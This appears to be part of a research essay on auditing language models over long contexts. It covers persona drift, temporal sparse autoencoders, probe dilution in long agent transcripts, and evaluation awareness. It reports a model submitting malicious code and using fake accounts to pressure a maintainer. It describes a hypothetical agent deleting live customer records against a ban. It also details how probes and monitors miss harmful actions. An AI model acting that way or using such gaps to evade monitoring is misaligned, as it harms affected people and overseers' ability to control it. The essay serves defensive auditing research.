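The content of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore depends heavily on what the user has just said, and conversation length alone does not explain the drift. Because users say different things late in a conversation, sending the same message after a short and a long conversation would isolate the effect of the history.

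In one case, a prompt that made Qwen act as a broker of insider information moved its position far from the assistant end, but the position returned after a series of ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. Like the scripted self-criticism about chakras, this suggests that new text can partly undo a shift.

Distance from the assistant persona also predicted how often models gave harmful answers. Lu and colleagues used role prompts to place models at different points on the axis, then asked them harmful questions. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which is only moderate because the axis does not identify which character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

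To test whether the position causes the behaviour, the team prevented activations from falling below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis. If $v$ is the axis, with length 1, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

With a threshold of 5, an activation with a projection of 2 gains $3v$, and one with a projection of 7 is unchanged. Applying this adjustment in several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. In replayed conversations, it also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions about having awakened it.

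The simulated users may not behave like real ones, and models may be less stable during coding than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in behaviour, not activations, during long coding sessions with 23 models. Some models drifted substantially, a few almost immediately, and condensing the earlier context did not reliably reverse the drift.

Neither Lampinen and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues measured factuality and persona in the same conversation. Holding activations above the threshold during the chakras conversation would test whether the two are connected. If the factuality margin recovered, the change of role would be a likely cause of the reversal. A connection is plausible because *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona in use, and that probes and steering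 work differently as a result.

### Features that ignore time

Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty, since their feature labels also depend on directions keeping their meaning. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace a related problem to how researchers train them. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $z_t$ its feature strengths, $D$ the dictionary and $R$ a penalty for using many features, training minimises

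$$\sum_t \big(\lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\big).$$

Each term in the autoencoder's training objective involves a single token, so shuffling the activations would leave the total unchanged. The activations already contain information from earlier text, but the objective does not reward the autoencoder for representing a continuing topic consistently across tokens. Statistically, this amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at every other token.

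Real activations do not fit this assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that the vectors from the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. Some of this is unavoidable, since 500 vectors span many directions. The activations also varied along more dimensions later in a text. An autoencoder that allows only a fixed number of active features may then represent two similar activations with different features, obscuring their similarity.

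Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

An attention layer computes the predictable part, $z_{p,t}$, from earlier activations. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the remaining, novel part, $z_{n,t}$. Only the novel part has to be sparse, so context can build up in the predictable part without counting toward the limit on active features.

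The method reconstructed activations of Gemma-2-2B about as accurately as ordinary autoencoders. To see what each part captured, the researchers split the activations into slowly and rapidly changing components. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow component, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary autoencoders. In stories, the predictable part grouped words from the same event. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a much smoother path. On word grids, it recovered the layout more clearly than the other methods. The chat test covered only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, too few to show a long drift.

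Temporal Feature Analysis could help locate a conversational shift by showing whether it lies in information carried over from earlier turns. It would not by itself reveal that a label had stopped applying, because it uses the same dictionary $D$ at every token. Lubana and colleagues did not test factuality and left most intervention tests to later work.

Other designs account for time differently. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one group of features to stay similar across neighbouring tokens and leaves the rest free to change. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a separate timescale for each feature, so researchers can pick out the slow ones and test them by steering. In that paper's comparison on two models, the novel features from Temporal Feature Analysis scored lower on an automated interpretability test.

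## How can a model be audited when its computation depends on a long context?

Auditors who examine a model's internals usually build their tools on short texts, because they know the right answers for those texts. When they apply the tools to a long text, they assume that a probe's alarm threshold, a feature's label and a circuit's list of components all still hold. That assumption can be wrong, as it was for the factuality direction that reversed during a conversation. The problem is greatest with agents, models that carry out a task by running commands and reading the results, since one task can fill the context with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

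### Misreading an agent's transcript

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a failing test in its payments software. The system prompt forbids changes to the live database. The agent reads source files, runs the tests dozens of times and accumulates 200,000 tokens of code and error messages. Near the end it deletes customer records from the live database, which it has mistaken for a test copy.

Suppose an auditor's probe for harmful actions averages its score over all tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above 0. The 1,000 tokens about the deletion score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a 2,000-token prompt, the average would be 2, and the probe would raise an alarm. In the full transcript of 200,000 tokens, the average is $(5{,}000 - 199{,}000)/200{,}000 = -0.97$, so the probe raises no alarm, even though the tokens about the deletion still score 5 each.

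The auditor also has a feature labelled "being tested", because on short prompts it was active on exam questions and benchmark instructions. In this transcript it may be active only because the text is full of software tests, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent suspected an evaluation. Even if the label is right, a longer text produces more false alarms. If the auditor sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of ordinary tokens exceed it, a 500-token prompt produces about 5 flags and this transcript about 2,000.

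Finally, the auditor knows a circuit from short prompts, where zeroing a few heads made the model ignore the system prompt's ban. Those heads seemed to carry information about the ban to the position where the model makes its decision. After 200,000 tokens, they may attend to the ban too weakly to matter, much as the retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B did when a list of links grew long. Other heads may also have taken over, since a model can use different circuits for different templates of the same task. Finding the original heads active would therefore not show that the ban still affected the decision.

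### Probes on inputs of 900,000 tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how badly input length can affect a probe. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks in the training data were short prompts of under 10,000 tokens and conversations of several turns. For the long tests, they surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the harmful ones similarly, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

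Every probe reads the residual stream at each token in a middle layer, but the designs combine the readings differently. The simplest takes the mean of a linear score. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, with a softmax over the whole input. MultiMax keeps only the highest score that each of its heads finds. A rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

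$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight. The team set each alarm threshold on separate short prompts. The table gives error rates in per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the input, for comparison.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs | Multi-turn attacks missed |
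|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

Taking a maximum over positions prevents dilution but makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If each position in a harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 2,000-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.2 per cent of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59 per cent of the time. One 20-head version of MultiMax missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 82 per cent of harmless long inputs. The rolling window is less sensitive to a single odd token.

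Training on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The rolling-window probe did almost as well without training on any long inputs. The activations at the harmful request must therefore have stayed similar enough to those from short prompts for the probe to work. The mean and attention probes failed largely because of how they combined the scores.

This is encouraging, but the code around the request, though on a related subject, mainly made the input longer without changing what the request meant. The multi-turn attacks are more like the payments transcript, because their purpose becomes clear only over several turns. Every method in the table missed at least 13 per cent of these attacks. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter, even though its training data included such conversations, and the probe also raised false alarms on 11 per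 cent of harmless conversations about security.

Many of these results have wide error margins, and they cover only inputs. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag an agent partway through its work.

### Suspicion of being tested

Earlier text can also change a model's behaviour if it suggests that the model is being tested. An audit that uses an artificial scenario may therefore produce behaviour that the model would not show in real use.

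The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that conclusion, describes language models that monitor an agent by reviewing its actions, its written reasoning or both. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a 凤凰网科技 news report on the findings. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote markedly less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

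In OpenAI's result, a sentence in the context changed the model's behaviour. The 96 per cent figure measures how often the possibility came up, not whether it changed what the model did. Neither result identifies the directions or heads involved. AISI's tests give auditors a reason to examine a model's internal computation, because the more a model can compute without writing it down, the less they can learn from its text alone. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best.

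Anthropic used internal evidence in its audit of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings showed a link between the model's awareness of a test and a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent and Opus 5 in 32 per cent.

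The summary *Evaluation Awareness* gives an earlier figure of about 29 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. That figure is not comparable because it counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

The 43 per cent figure is better evidence about the model's internals than a count of written remarks, because Anthropic has found that its models do not always state such awareness. But the judge's decision that a reading was connected to a choice does not show that the model would have chosen differently without the suspicion. The readings also depend on labels that may not stay accurate throughout a long transcript. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the suspicion affects behaviour, or in which direction.

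Researchers could measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing its representation of a test and rerunning the same scenarios. They would compare the results with runs in which they suppressed a random direction of equal size. If the true rate of misbehaviour were 3 per cent with the suspicion intact and 9 per cent without it, each condition would need about 240 runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

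An incident in July 2026 shows why the model's own account is not enough for an audit. During AISI's tests of hacking ability, Mythos 5 acted against real people outside the exercise. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

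Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's suspicion that it is being tested may therefore accompany bad behaviour without explaining it. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

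Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation caused the improvement.

### Checks for long transcripts

Auditors can ask the same question at several points in a transcript. For the payments agent, they could copy the context after 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, add "Is this database live?" to each copy, and record the answer and the probe's margin between "Yes" and "No". They then discard the copies, and the original run is unaffected. The software can reuse the stored computation for the transcript and process only the question.

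Each copy should also receive general-knowledge questions with settled answers. If the margin on the database question falls from 4 to −2 while the margin on general facts stays near 5, the change is specific to the database. If both margins fall but the model still answers the general questions correctly, the probe has probably stopped working.

This method has two weaknesses. The question may itself look like a test, and the answer may not match what the model does next, as the simulated attacks showed. Auditors should therefore also record activations just before the agent acts, without asking it a question.

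A probe needs training examples from many kinds of context, including long codebases, role-play and extended conversations. Each kind should include examples with and without the property the probe is meant to detect. Otherwise the probe may detect something else, like the truth probe that had learned to detect obedience. The test set should contain whole transcripts that were not used in training, because neighbouring activations are so similar that a random split of tokens would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

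The threshold must also account for the length of the text. Suppose a probe flags a text when its highest score at any position crosses the threshold, and it should raise a false alarm on only 1 per cent of harmless texts. If positions were independent, the false alarm rate per position could be about 1 in 200,000 for a 2,000-token text, but only about 1 in 90 million for a 900,000-token text. Auditors can't estimate such a low rate without a lot of harmless long text.

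An auditor needs to intervene late in a transcript to check a probe's reading there, because an effect measured early may not persist, as steering Gemma after the chakras conversation showed. The auditor of the payments agent could suppress the "being tested" feature just before the deletion. If the agent then handled the software tests differently but was just as careful with data as before, the label was probably wrong for this transcript.

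Researchers can compare circuits by placing the same decision after a short context and a long one, then using the same method to search for a circuit in each. They should repeat the search within each context as a baseline, and run the short-context circuit on the long context to see whether it still accounts for the decision.

Searching for circuits over a long context can take too much memory, because the search needs activations from many layers. Kramár and colleagues used long-input activations from a single layer for training, and even those did not fit in their accelerators' memory. It is more practical to patch a few positions, such as the ban in the system prompt, the output that names the database and the last token before the deletion. If replacing the keys and values at the ban with those from a permissive instruction makes the deletion no more likely, the ban had probably stopped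 restraining the agent through those keys and values.

### How many transcripts are enough?

All of these checks work on transcripts that someone has chosen, and a rare behaviour may appear in none of them. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of contexts, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

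An auditor needs 299 independent samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if it occurs in 1 per cent of contexts. The auditor needs 29 samples if the rate is 10 per cent, and 2,995 if it is 0.1 per cent. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 299 samples, the auditor can conclude only that its rate is probably below 1 per cent.

At 200,000 tokens each, 299 transcripts contain about 60 million tokens. Having the model read them once would cost about $480 at $8 per million input tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Producing realistic transcripts and checking the suspicious ones by hand would cost far more.

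The formula also assumes that every sample is independent and that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. Taking 30 checkpoints from each of ten transcripts gives 300 readings, but readings from the same transcript tend to agree. With $m$ readings per transcript and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 readings give as much information as about 19 independent ones. If a probe misses 26 per cent of cases, as the rolling-window probe did on multi-turn attacks, the auditor needs 405 independent samples instead of 299.

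The samples must also match real use, which may be the hardest condition to meet. If a behaviour appears only after 100,000 tokens, short prompts will never reveal it. An audit can also miss a behaviour if the model considers that it might be in a test. In the worst case, the model would behave well whenever it considered this. If it considered this in 96 per cent of audit runs, only the other 4 per cent would be informative, and finding a behaviour with a true rate of 1 per cent would take about 7,500 runs.

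Sampling has to continue after deployment, because experience with Mythos Preview suggests that developers can't obtain all the relevant contexts in advance. Anthropic reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. But IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that long runs with network access were hard to test in that time, and that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use.

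Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is low expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and that the company's tests have not found. It also acknowledges that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### What stability makes possible

Auditing a model across contexts seems possible because at least some of its computations in different contexts appear to be related. The rolling-window probe transferred from short prompts to inputs about a hundred times as long. Gemma's factuality direction still worked on general facts after the chakras conversation. Many of the same heads also represent a task whether it is given through instructions or examples.

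Auditors can therefore start with components and directions that have stayed stable across varied contexts, and measure how strongly they act and what signals they receive. In the payments transcript, they could identify the heads that retrieve instructions and record how strongly those heads attend to the ban at each step. A steady decline would warn auditors before the agent touched the database, even though the same heads were still retrieving instructions. Measuring attention alone would miss a change in the information those heads pass on.

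Probes also use little enough computation to run on every input, and a slower check can handle the uncertain cases. When Kramár and colleagues passed about 8 per cent of inputs from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the error margins were wide. It cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Google has since added misuse probes based on this work to the public versions of Gemini.
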